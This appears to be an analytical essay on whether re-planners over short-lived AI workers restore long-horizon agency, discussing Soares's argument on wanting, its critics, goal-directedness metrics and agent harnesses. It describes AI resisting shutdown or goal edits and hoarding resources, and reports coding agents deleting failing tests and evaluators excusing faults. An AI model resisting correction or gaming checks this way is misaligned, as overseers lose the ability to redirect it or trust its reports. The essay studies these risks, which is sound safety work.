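# Does a persistent re-planner over short-horizon AI workers bring back long-horizon agency?

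## What is a re-planner, and why does research seem to need one?

Developers now often run AI models in teams. A program splits a large job into pieces, hands each piece to a separate call to a model, and combines the results. A *worker* is an AI system with one bounded task, which ends when the worker hands in its result. A *re-planner* is whatever keeps the project's goal from start to finish and revises the plan as results come in. It may be a person, a model, or a model together with its files. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have tended to favor such workers, because a system with nothing to gain beyond its present task has little reason to scheme for the future. But research also needs a re-planner to keep deciding what the next tasks should be, and it looks much like the long-horizon agent that designers hoped to avoid by keeping tasks short.

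*OneDayAgent* (2026), a design for handling long everyday requests, has a typical layout. A planner turns the user's request into an ordered list of subtasks. A language model works through them one at a time, each with its own local objective. The surrounding software keeps the original request as the intent that every subtask must serve. Later subtasks inherit the accumulated state of the job but not the full trace of earlier ones, and a final component combines the answers into one product. The design is meant to keep the system from overloading a single run, drifting away from the goal, or losing track of what it has already done.

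Engineers have names for these parts. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software that calls models, passes text between them and stores their notes. The *plan record* is the set of written goals, task lists and progress notes that carry a project from one model call to the next. An *orchestrator* is a model that assigns tasks to other models, and it counts as a re-planner only if it also revises the plan. If the list of subtasks never changes, the system only needs a way to keep track of them.

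### Why short horizons appealed

A system's *horizon* is how far ahead its training reward, or its planning, reaches. Reinforcement learning, a common method for training models to act, scores what a model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the score depends on where a project stands after twelve weeks, securing extra computing budget in week one helps, because the budget will be useful whatever the project turns out to need. Staying switched on also helps, and so can hiding an embarrassing result from the *overseer* (the person, model or procedure that judges the system's steps), because a worried overseer might cancel the work. Training can reward these behaviours without any malice in the model, as long as the reward arrives late enough for them to affect it.

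An AI scored only on a short task has less to gain from gathering resources or fooling its overseer, because the effort comes during the task but most of the benefit comes after scoring ends. *Myopic training* takes this idea to its limit by rewarding each action only for its immediate result or assessment.

Short horizons remove only one motive for misbehaviour, the prospect of gaining something after the task ends. A worker may still fake a test result if doing so benefits it before then. A model also brings habits from earlier training into every new task, so a short task does not guarantee that the worker has only short-term goals. Still, the motive that short horizons remove lies behind the failures safety researchers fear most, so a design that removed it with only modest drawbacks would be worth having.

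### The plan that nobody can write in advance

A twelve-week research project might consist of 600 worker tasks, ten per working day. If the results require a choice between two viable directions at the end of each day, the project involves 60 decisions.

Without a re-planner, this project's designers would have to write instructions beforehand for every course the findings might take. Sixty decisions with two options each give 2^60 paths, about 1.15 × 10^18, which would take a program more than 36 years to write out at a billion paths per second. A re-planner makes only the 60 decisions that arise on the path the project takes.

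Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has described reasoners as "a way of compressing plans". He did so in a comment that a reader later quoted in the thread under his 2023 post on long-horizon tasks. His example is a person doing biology experiments. A plan that replaced this person would be an enormous decision tree, with a follow-up for every possible result at each step. The tree would be hard to store and also hard to write. The right response to a surprising result is often to digest it and rearrange one's concepts, and whoever writes the tree must do this in advance for every result that might occur. A reasoner who is present during the experiments only has to do it for the results that actually occur.

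He argues that the figure of 2^60, if anything, understates how hard it is to plan in advance, because it assumes that both directions at every fork are known on day one. In real research, a finding in week four may suggest an experiment that nobody could have described in week one.

Computer scientists had much the same argument about robots in the 1980s. Several had proposed working out beforehand what a robot should do in every possible situation, so that it could look up the right action in a table. Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, made the idea precise in order to attack it. He defined a universal plan as a function from possible situations to primitive actions, which are actions the agent can carry out at once. This definition rules out a table entry such as "think about it and decide".

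His attack is a counting argument:

- With n independent yes-or-no sensors there are 2^n situations. With a primitive actions, which the agent may combine, there are 2^a things it could do in each. That makes (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans.
- Suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g logic gates. There are 16 types of gate and a limited number of ways to wire them up, so at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits exist.
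- Small circuits are therefore far too few to go round. Ginsberg concludes that a typical universal plan needs a number of gates on the order of 2^n.

Sixty yes-or-no findings bring the figure back to about 10^18. Simplifying the actions does not help either, because a plan that settles only whether to act, and not how, grows in the same way.

The proof covers typical plans, and a particular plan may be far more compact. If the right choice each day in the twelve-week project depended only on how many earlier decisions had gone one way, and not on which ones, then 1,830 table entries would cover all sixty decisions, and a spreadsheet could run the project. The question is whether research is like that. Ginsberg's best reply to the corresponding point about robots is an anecdote. Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", had defended the idea with the example of a baby that wanders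 through a room knocking over the robot's blocks. He argued that in such an unpredictable place, one should prepare for contingencies in advance. Ginsberg imagines himself in the robot's position. The first time the baby moves a block, he puts it back. The second time, he might carry both blocks at once, place the other block first, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice would depend on, among other things, whose baby it was. What to do next depends on details that no designer would have thought to put in the table, and much the same is true in a laboratory after a failed experiment.

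Ginsberg allowed two exceptions to his argument. Nils Nilsson, another researcher he discusses, had suggested that some entries in the table could read "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the problem, but only because the table then merely stores ready-made answers while a planner does the hard part. Such an entry calls a re-planner. Ginsberg also conceded that one can prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, provided one either expects to replan when something unlikely happens or accepts that the agent's abilities will always be limited. A written playbook might settle fifty of the sixty decisions in the twelve-week project, but the other ten would be the surprising ones, which are presumably the reason for doing the research.

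What does the argument establish? Someone must exercise judgement while the project is running. It does not follow that the same mind must do so every time. Sixty strangers could make one decision each, if each received the goal and the record so far. The goal and the record have to last; the judge need not. (People dispute whether a chain of such consultations amounts to wanting the goal.)

### Projects whose plan can be supplied

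Some very long jobs need no judgement about direction, and experiments on them give a fair idea of what short-lived workers can do alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen. Each model was given a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to keep carrying out the steps.

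All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, but keeping going was hard. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns when answering without written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues then doctored the record of earlier turns and found that a model made more new errors when its past answers contained more errors. This was also true of larger models, but not of models that reasoned in writing before answering. Those models could also take many more steps in one go. The longest sum that GPT-5 could complete in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy had over 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet.

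The paper also gives a formula for how errors add up. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of an error-free run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. In the twelve-week project, workers who get 99 percent of their tasks right would have an even chance of making at least one error by task 69. For an even chance of completing 600 tasks without an error, each worker would need to be right about 99.88 percent of the time. A review after every ten tasks could keep errors from accumulating this way, since it is also a chance to catch them. At 99 percent accuracy, about nine in ten batches would contain no errors.

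Late in the same year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how far a system can get by catching mistakes at every step. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. MAKER used a fresh model call for each move. Each call received only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

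The system sampled several answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. It threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since both tend to go with confused reasoning. Voting works well when errors are rare and independent. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single sampled answer is right and k is the required lead. If workers err once in a thousand steps, a run of a million unchecked steps will almost certainly contain an error, but with a lead of three, the chance of a flawless run is about 99.9 percent. MAKER finished without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Small steps also cost less by the paper's calculation, because the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each worker's task.

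Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit here too. A worker with one tiny task needs to see very little of the world, which makes it easier to confine and audit, and independent workers on the same step have less opportunity to collude. This is persuasive as a claim about workers, but MAKER didn't need a re-planner, because its strategy came in the prompt and was correct for all million moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They separate "insights" from execution, study only execution, and ask whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break into such small steps. In an appendix, they test a version in which models also propose and vote on how to split up the problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

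Very small steps can fail even when the plan is supplied. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. With one call per move and the same kind of voting, o4-mini solved 76 percent of runs at n = 11, which takes 143 moves, but only 16 percent at n = 12. Errors had been uniformly rare in the Towers of Hanoi, but here they were concentrated in a few hard moves. The model got those moves wrong more than half the time, so adding votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win. The next worker, with no memory of the earlier moves, then continued from the wrong position. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had each call simulate eight moves instead of one and pooled the overlapping forecasts, which raised success at n = 13 to 76 percent. Workers may therefore need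 a little foresight again to be reliable, though planning eight moves within one task is very different from having a reward that depends on the end of the game.

The stretches of research between decisions may well resemble these puzzles. A batch of ten assays, or a sweep through settings of a simulation, already has a plan, and short-lived workers with good error checks could probably carry it out. The sixty decisions are different from the puzzles, where the strategy never turns out to be wrong and the current position holds everything the next worker needs to know. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history from a model's view reduced its errors, but warned that this works only because the running total already contains all that matters. In a research project, a failed control from week two may be needed to explain an odd reading in week nine. MAKER's voting method is also hard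 to apply to the choice of a research direction, because it counts exact matches between answers.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a diagnosis of where AI agents break down on long jobs, describes how an agent can understand the overall objective and still divide it badly, for example by omitting a prerequisite or picking an approach that exhausts the budget. As plans grow deeper, agents that do not check their plans become more likely to commit to steps that look sensible locally but damage the whole. Checking each worker separately can miss these mistakes, because every worker may have done its own task perfectly. Something has to compare the plan with the goal to catch them.

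### How often the plan needs another look

The need for a re-planner grows with how often results overturn plans, so the interval of ten tasks matters. If findings changed the project's direction only once every hundred tasks, there would be six decisions and 64 paths, and a diligent committee could plan for all of them before the start. With a decision after every task, there would be 2^600 paths.

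Experiments from the early 1990s looked at the opposite problem, reconsidering too often. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, even while the agent stops to think. They used the grid to test agents that commit to their current plan and ignore most new options that conflict with it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version and found that this kind of commitment helped the agent perform better.

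A few years later, Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the work with more settings, running 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The committed agent did better overall. Its advantage was small when the world changed slowly, since there was time to think about everything. The advantage grew as the world sped up and then shrank again, but it never became a disadvantage in the range tested. In a faster world, an agent could miss opportunities either by stopping to think or by ignoring new ones, and at the fastest setting both agents failed at nearly everything.

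The lesson applies only loosely to research, because most laboratory results, unlike Pollack's tiles, will still be there after a morning's deliberation, although budgets and deadlines do run down. It still gives some reason to expect that a sensible re-planner will leave its workers alone for a stretch and not reopen the plan after every result. The experimenters varied how readily the agent gave up a plan, but they fixed what it scored points for. Keeping a plan is different from keeping a goal, and a good re-planner has to be flexible about the plan because the goal stays fixed.

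### Three questions inside one worry

The claim that a re-planner "reintroduces agency" means that the system now steadily pursues a distant outcome as circumstances change, even though it was built not to. The claim combines three questions, which can have different answers for the same project.

One can test whether the whole system (the re-planner, workers, scaffold and plan record together) steers to a distant outcome despite obstacles without looking inside any of its parts. For example, one could close off the favoured direction in week three, halve the budget in week six, and see whether the project still reaches its goal. The twelve-week project should pass almost by design, since its re-planner is there to cope with surprises. Steering of this kind is close to what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. MAKER is a less clear case because it reached a distant outcome,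 but its strategy already covered everything that happened along the way.

To tell whether any component was trained or rewarded for distant results, one has to look at how the developers made it, because behaviour alone may not settle the question. Two re-planners could issue the same sixty decisions even if developers rewarded one for results at the end of twelve weeks and the other each day for an overseer's opinion of that day's plan. Only the reward for the twelve-week result gives a re-planner an incentive to hoard budget in week one.

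Does any component resist having its goal changed? Suppose that in week seven the funders want the project to look for something else, and someone edits the goal in the plan record. One re-planner might read the new goal and carry on as competently as before. Another might quietly keep assigning tasks that serve the old goal, or change the record back. This resistance is the trait that makes a system hard to correct, and humans can have it too. A human director whose career depends on the original goal might well resist the change more than a model that reads its instructions afresh every morning.

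## Does a system that keeps re-planning towards a goal thereby want it?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) argues that a system that keeps re-planning towards a goal does want it, in one sense of "want". Some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

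A system carrying out a long task in a large world that it can only partly see will meet surprises that upset its plans. To reach the intended outcome anyway, it must find a way round each surprise and then turn back towards the same target. A system that reliably finishes long tasks therefore keeps reorienting towards one target, and this behaviour is all that Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He makes no claim about feelings or inner states. His example, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. People might start to say that this blender wants to blend apples, though nobody thinks that of an ordinary one.

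By this definition, the twelve-week project wants its result if it still reaches it after setbacks. The re-planner does the reorienting, because no worker lasts long enough to do it. Soares calls the connection almost tautological, so the dispute is mostly about what follows from it.

Soares also concludes that the target need not be one that anybody requested. Human wants for good meals and admiring friends once led to having many descendants, and an alien watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted descendants, but people later invented birth control. In the same way, training an AI on long tasks may produce a system that steadily pursues a tangle of things that merely went along with success in training. Such a system has also become very good at removing whatever blocks its plans, so to it, Soares writes, a shutdown is "just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench".

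Soares admits that he argues even less for the claim about mistaken targets than for the rest. The inference about shutdown also depends on the assumption that skill at handling obstacles such as a failed experiment carries over to obstacles such as a worried human.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, objected in the comments. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would best bring about X?" Its answers will take account of obstacles, and X will tend to happen if someone connects the system to equipment that carries out those actions. But if the system answers just as well when asked about Y, it never wanted X. It is good at working out which actions lead to which results, and anyone can change its aim by changing the prompt.

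Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test for. Christiano thought that Soares's post was persuasive because it evoked those wants, but that it established only the harmless kind. One claim is that if an AI completes a long task, the overall system by definition wanted the result. Another is that if an AI wants something, it will undermine tests and safety measures. Each claim may be reasonable with its own meaning of "want", but combining them requires changing the meaning partway through, which Christiano called a sleight of hand. He added that agents built from language models were already reorienting after obstacles in 2023. People who said that these models did not want things must therefore have meant something else, for instance that the models had no preferences about their own training and no preferences that stayed the same over time.

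Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thought a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. But he tied this to general competence rather than task length. If he is right, a model that makes sixty linked decisions is not much more likely to want things than one that answers sixty unrelated questions after the same training.

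In the earlier comment about reasoners as compressed plans, Soares considered an AI that only answers questions. It cannot hand over a complete plan for a research project, for the same reason that nobody can write out 2^60 paths. It might find no plan, or run out of memory and time. It might propose a plan that involves running another reasoner on the spot, in which case people need to worry about that reasoner. Or it might ask people to keep feeding it observations and to carry out one action at a time, usually without understanding the action. Soares argued that calling this last system an oracle only makes people feel better about it, because people now run the project by following its answers.

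But a system can also re-plan afresh at each step, as a reply in the thread suggested. The sixty strangers would work this way, and so would a model that the scaffold consults every evening. Nothing inside the model has to last until the next evening, and in each call the model may aim only to give a good answer.

This seems right, though incomplete. Soares's point about inscrutable actions shows that bad answers could do a great deal of harm, but not that a lasting desire must produce them. For sixty separate calls to pull a project towards a hidden target, they would all have to lean the same way without communicating. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the calls went to unrelated models, but less so if they all went to the same model, which has the same inclinations on each call even though it remembers nothing from the others.

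### A tool inside an agent

Another commenter, trying to state the worried side's case fairly, suggested that the answer depends on what one counts as the system. If the system is only a model that will serve any goal, its inputs and outputs need not look alarming. If it also includes a scaffold that keeps prompting the model for the next step, the whole may fit a description of something that wants an outcome, perhaps in a worrying way. Similarly, a calculator is a tool by itself and remains one when it is part of a larger machine that is not a tool.

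Drawing the larger box matters because developers improve the whole system, not just the model. As projects get harder, a system that clears its own obstacles becomes more valuable, so developers have reason to give it more freedom to act. Repeat this often enough and the result could be dangerous even though no network inside has goals of its own about the outside world. (The commenter personally expected strong forces to push the other way. Yudkowsky has made a related argument, that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole.)

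Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, made the more reassuring comparison of a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whom a far-sighted manager keeps redirecting. The employee cares about today's assignment, and the firm still meets its long-term goals. In the agents of 2023, people had written the software that did the redirecting, and they could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt thought it at least plausible that this would remain true, but said it would not if most of an agent's power came to depend on heavy reinforcement learning.

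One objection is that firms work because bosses use incentives to make their staff want things. The reply is that the staff may well want something, but it need not be long-term, and that how dangerous a want is depends a lot on its time horizon.

Greenblatt's comparison is a good defence of workers, but it helps less with re-planners, because the arrangement includes a manager who cares about the distant outcome. If the scaffold is fixed code that asks a model the same question every evening, the manager is whoever wrote the goal and the code. If a model decides what the workers do next, rewrites the plan and chooses which questions to ask, that model is doing the manager's job, and the comparison leaves open what that manager is like.

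Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that none of this contradicted Soares. He argued that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want, in a way that people can see and control, would be very safe but would still want things, and that Soares had not mentioned "hidden uncontrollable wanting" in his title. Kokotajlo preferred to settle whether long tasks go with wanting before arguing about whether the wants will stay visible. He agreed with Greenblatt that a lot of reinforcement learning would make it doubtful that they will. By this point the two men were describing the same agents in much the same way, but Greenblatt thought Soares had claimed more than this in his post, and Kokotajlo disagreed.

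### Changing the goal at decision 30

Suppose the goal of the twelve-week project is to find an additive that makes a battery last longer. At decision 30, on the last day of week six, someone changes the goal line in the plan record to faster charging.

On Christiano's view of prompted models, a re-planner whose written goal is changed from longer battery life to faster charging will plan as well for the new goal as it did for the old one, and no component will resist the change. Kokotajlo could expect the same behaviour but say that the system wanted a longer-lasting battery for six weeks and has wanted a faster-charging one since. That description concerns whether the whole system steers towards a distant outcome, which it does both before and after the edit.

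Soares's argument is about more capable systems than those of 2023, and it allows for two different results. The re-planner may treat the edit as an obstacle and work round it. Or it may have been pursuing the overseer's good opinion rather than battery life, in which case it would accept the edit at once, because working on charging now earns that good opinion. Compliance would show that the re-planner was not attached to battery life, but it might still be attached to another goal.

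One would have to ask the developers whether they trained any component with rewards for distant outcomes, because no result of this experiment would show that.

The test is also too easy to pass, because a fresh model call that sees only the edited record has no information about the earlier goal and so cannot defend it. A fairer version would announce the change at decision 25 and watch whether the re-planner uses the next five days to commit the remaining budget to battery life. Even then, six weeks of notes about battery life may draw the re-planner back to the old question, so it could fail the test without wanting anything. One could check for this by giving the same record to a different model that had no part in the first half. If that model drifts back just as often, the notes are probably the cause.

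Soares uses chess programs as an early example of wanting, since a good one steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A critic in the thread pointed out that the program does nothing to stop you from flipping the board over, so it only overcomes obstacles within the game. A re-planner might likewise cope with failed assays and lost funding but treat an edit to its goal as the next instruction.

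Much of the disagreement is about whether that boundary will hold as systems improve, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. In real projects, people often get in the way, as when suppliers cancel orders or committees postpone approval, and a capable re-planner will learn to work round them. The person who edits the goal line differs from these people in having authority, so the boundary holds only if the re-planner recognises that authority and defers to it.

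People do not always defend their goals either. One commenter compared many of their own wants to an apple-pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes without a struggle when they are not. Another replied that the owner's desire for money or status outlasts the business. If re-planners are like this, they may easily give up the goal of battery life but keep pursuing another goal that does not appear in the plan record.

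### Does everything maximise something?

An old objection to describing systems this way is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. If a system makes sixty decisions, we can define a function that gives 1 for exactly those decisions and 0 otherwise, and the system maximises it perfectly. In the same sense, a rock maximises lying where it is. If everything acts as though it wants something, then saying that a system does so doesn't help us predict its behaviour, and several arguments about dangerous AI are undermined. A commenter on Soares's post also raised this objection.

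The behaviourist definition of wanting partly escapes this objection, because it concerns what happens from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A made-up utility function fits one run after the fact but doesn't predict what the re-planner will do at decision 31 if the goal line changes. Still, somebody has to specify which outcomes count and how much better than chance the system must do, and participants in the thread never did. One of them put the odds at 70 percent that AI would write novels as good as a typical bookshop's by December 2025, and thought it could probably do so while remaining a mere tool. Others replied that "tool-like" was the point in dispute and that nobody knew how to measure it.

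MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to measure something close to it. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us to predict it. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. To test the idea that it wants the cheese, they give a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. They then model a fallible cheese-seeker that chooses each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 this model tosses a coin, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The score measures how much better the best-fitting version predicts the mouse than a coin toss does:

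score = average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best-fitting model − log(1/2)

For this mouse the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

If the list of things a system might care about includes its own actions, any fixed rule gets the maximum score for wanting to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues can avoid this trivial result by leaving the system's actions off the list. If the list contains only the battery's properties, the re-planner scores well only when the hypothesis that it cares about the battery predicts its choices.

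The score for the sixty decisions depends heavily on this list. If every fork has two options, a flawless project can score up to 60 × 0.69, or about 41.6, so a long project can provide far more evidence of a goal than a single short task. Assume that the re-planner always picks the best option for the current goal line, that the stakes are equal at every fork, and that after the edit at decision 30, the best option for charging is also best for battery life half the time. An observer who scores all sixty decisions against battery life will count 45 matches, for a score of only about 7.8. An observer who scores each decision against the goal line in force at the time will count sixty matches, for a score of about 41.6.

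When a system takes instructions, MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the targets it is scored against. Comparing its score for the goal line with its score for battery life distinguishes two cases that the word "want" covers. A re-planner that people can redirect scores high against the goal line and much lower against battery life. One that keeps pursuing its original aim when redirected shows the opposite pattern.

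They also prove that if decisions can affect a distant outcome only through tomorrow's state, those decisions must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards the distant outcome. An observer therefore need not wait twelve weeks for signs that a re-planner has a goal. But these signs do not reveal how far ahead the re-planner is looking, because one that cares only about leaving the project in good shape tomorrow will produce the same signs.

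The method has been tested only in small trials. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score against the stated goal fell as the experimenters made the goal easier to reach, because more behaviours would have reached it. This fits Soares's emphasis on obstacles, since an outcome that almost any behaviour would have produced is poor evidence that the system wanted it. The score can be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to list the variable the system cares about, and a hidden target is such a variable.

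### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant abilities that a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In March and April 2025, researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the whole task of measuring and stacking up to five simulated blocks. They estimated the models' abilities by testing each part of a task separately. If random towers average 15 centimetres, a model's abilities would let it build an 18-centimetre tower, and it builds a 17-centimetre one, it scores two thirds.

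Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. The measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would repeat them, but every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the only job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

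Roughly the same models ranked highest in every task. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower after it fell down, a small-scale version of Soares's obstacles. This slightly complicates Christiano's picture, because the prompt set the goal but persistence seems to be partly a property of the model. The same edit to the line stating the goal could therefore redirect a persistent re-planner or one that gives up easily. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they had put in the prompt, so their results cannot show whether a model also has goals that nobody gave it.

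*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one small sign that a model can pursue a target nobody requested. The experimenters had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through mazes written out as text. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time.

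Calling this wanting keys would be a stretch, because the model nearly always reached the goal when the door was gone, and keys in games usually do open something. But it is the kind of pull Soares described when he wrote about correlates, where a system is drawn to something that often accompanies success even when it no longer helps.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's beliefs and plans from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in writing, this activity held a rough map and plans reaching several moves ahead. Afterwards it held less of the map and more about the next move. They argue for such methods because behaviour can mislead. A model may fail because it lacks ability rather than drive, and a model with bad goals may behave well when that serves it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that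 behavioural measures work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified and when several agents interact. All of these conditions are present in a research project run by a team of models.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split models' errors into *bias*, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and *variance*, the tendency to go wrong differently each time. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. This is closer to the opposite of what one might expect if long tasks required steady pursuit of a target and the target was often wrong, since failures would then look purposeful. The study ran each model at least 30 times on each question, and its tests covered science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Larger models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions,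 but not on the hardest ones.

This is evidence against the view that models of that generation steadily pursued the wrong thing. It is weaker evidence against Soares's main claim, that *success* at long tasks goes with steady pursuit, because a system that fails in a different way each time is not succeeding. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduces the share of error that comes from variance. MAKER's voting did this for its puzzle, and a re-planner that compares each day's results with the goal might do something similar for research. Such checks remove scattered mistakes more easily than repeated ones, so a whole project may be much steadier than the models inside it, and the remaining errors may all point the same way.

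### Wanting other things as well

Even a system that strongly wants a distant outcome need not fight the people who run it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a review of Soares's post, written when readers of the forum LessWrong were voting on the best posts of 2023. He thought the post's central insight was correct and important, though not new. The insight is that people who worry about AI are relieved to hear that models do not autonomously pursue long-term goals, but investors try to fix this, and fixing it would remove the reason for relief. Byrnes still voted strongly against the post, partly because it did not engage with any of the well-known ways a system could pursue long-term goals without fighting the people who run it. He described three.

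An AI could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people often do. If the second desire is strong enough, the AI will act on it when the two conflict. At decision 30, such a re-planner might regret the lost work on battery life and still change course, because it cares more about respecting the decision of those in charge. It would pass any behaviourist test for wanting until someone with authority told it to stop.

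Another option is to shape the AI's wants so that betraying people never appeals to it, even in situations unlike its training. Byrnes had in mind training that evaluates the steps a system takes as well as the results. He thought the idea was sound in principle but was sceptical about how well it would work in practice.

The remaining option is to avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, for example by keeping people in the loop and using AI only to answer questions. Byrnes acknowledged that economic pressure works against this. Soares's description of the oracle points to another difficulty. A scientist could make all sixty decisions in the twelve-week project herself, with a model advising her. She is the re-planner if she can evaluate the advice, but the model is the re-planner if she cannot follow its reasoning and approves its advice each evening because it has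 worked so far.

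## Where are the lasting goals kept in systems that work this way?

The scientist who approves a model's advice each evening supplies the project's goal, while the model supplies the plans. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt co-wrote in 2024, offers a way to describe such arrangements. It separates four things that an agent usually has:

- Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve, such as a cup of tea.
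- Implementation capacity is the ability to act, which for tea means hands and legs.
- Situational awareness is an understanding of the world that bears on the goal, such as knowing where the kettle is.
- Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that serve the goal in that situation, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on.

A person making tea has the goal, understands the situation, plans and acts, but different systems can supply these four parts. Someone who consults a coach keeps the goal and describes the situation, and the coach only plans. A doctor treating a patient in a coma plans and acts, but takes the goal from the patient's wishes. In a publicly traded company, the goal of maximising shareholder value belongs to a legal entity that cannot think, and the board of directors plans on its behalf.

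The goal of a long AI project, like that of a company, can be kept in something that has no mind. There are five likely places for it: the model's weights, its running context, the plan record, the scaffold's code, and a person's memory. *Weights* are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and they normally stay fixed while the model works. The *running context* is the text that a model can read during one session. The plan record and the scaffold's code outlast any session.

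### Sessions that start from nothing

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that recall gets worse as this text grows. Developers therefore often run a long project as a series of sessions. Each new session starts with no information about the earlier ones except what is in saved files.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a scaffold, or "harness", for this situation. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) explains the steps. An initializer agent runs once and turns the user's request into a list of features and a start-up script. The scaffold then starts a coding agent repeatedly. Each time, the agent works on one feature, runs the tests, leaves a progress note and saves the code.

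The coding agents are supposed to leave the list of features alone, but nothing prevents them from changing it. Agents commonly deleted failing tests to make the results look better, so Anthropic wrote in the prompt that this is unacceptable. It also stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models overwrote JSON less often than ordinary text, according to a talk by its staff at the AI Engineer conference. The list hardly changes after the initializer writes it, so this system has a lasting goal but not much of a re-planner.

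In March 2026, Anthropic described a successor in which a planner model writes the detailed specification that users had to supply to the earlier harness. The planner works from a prompt of one to four sentences. Given a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker, it listed 16 features and spread them over ten rounds of work. Before each round, the coding agent and a separate evaluator agreed in a file on what would count as finished. The overall specification stayed the same, while the detailed plan changed every round.

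Anthropic added the evaluator because agents praised their own mediocre work. At first the evaluator was also too lenient. It would find a real fault, then dismiss it and approve the work.

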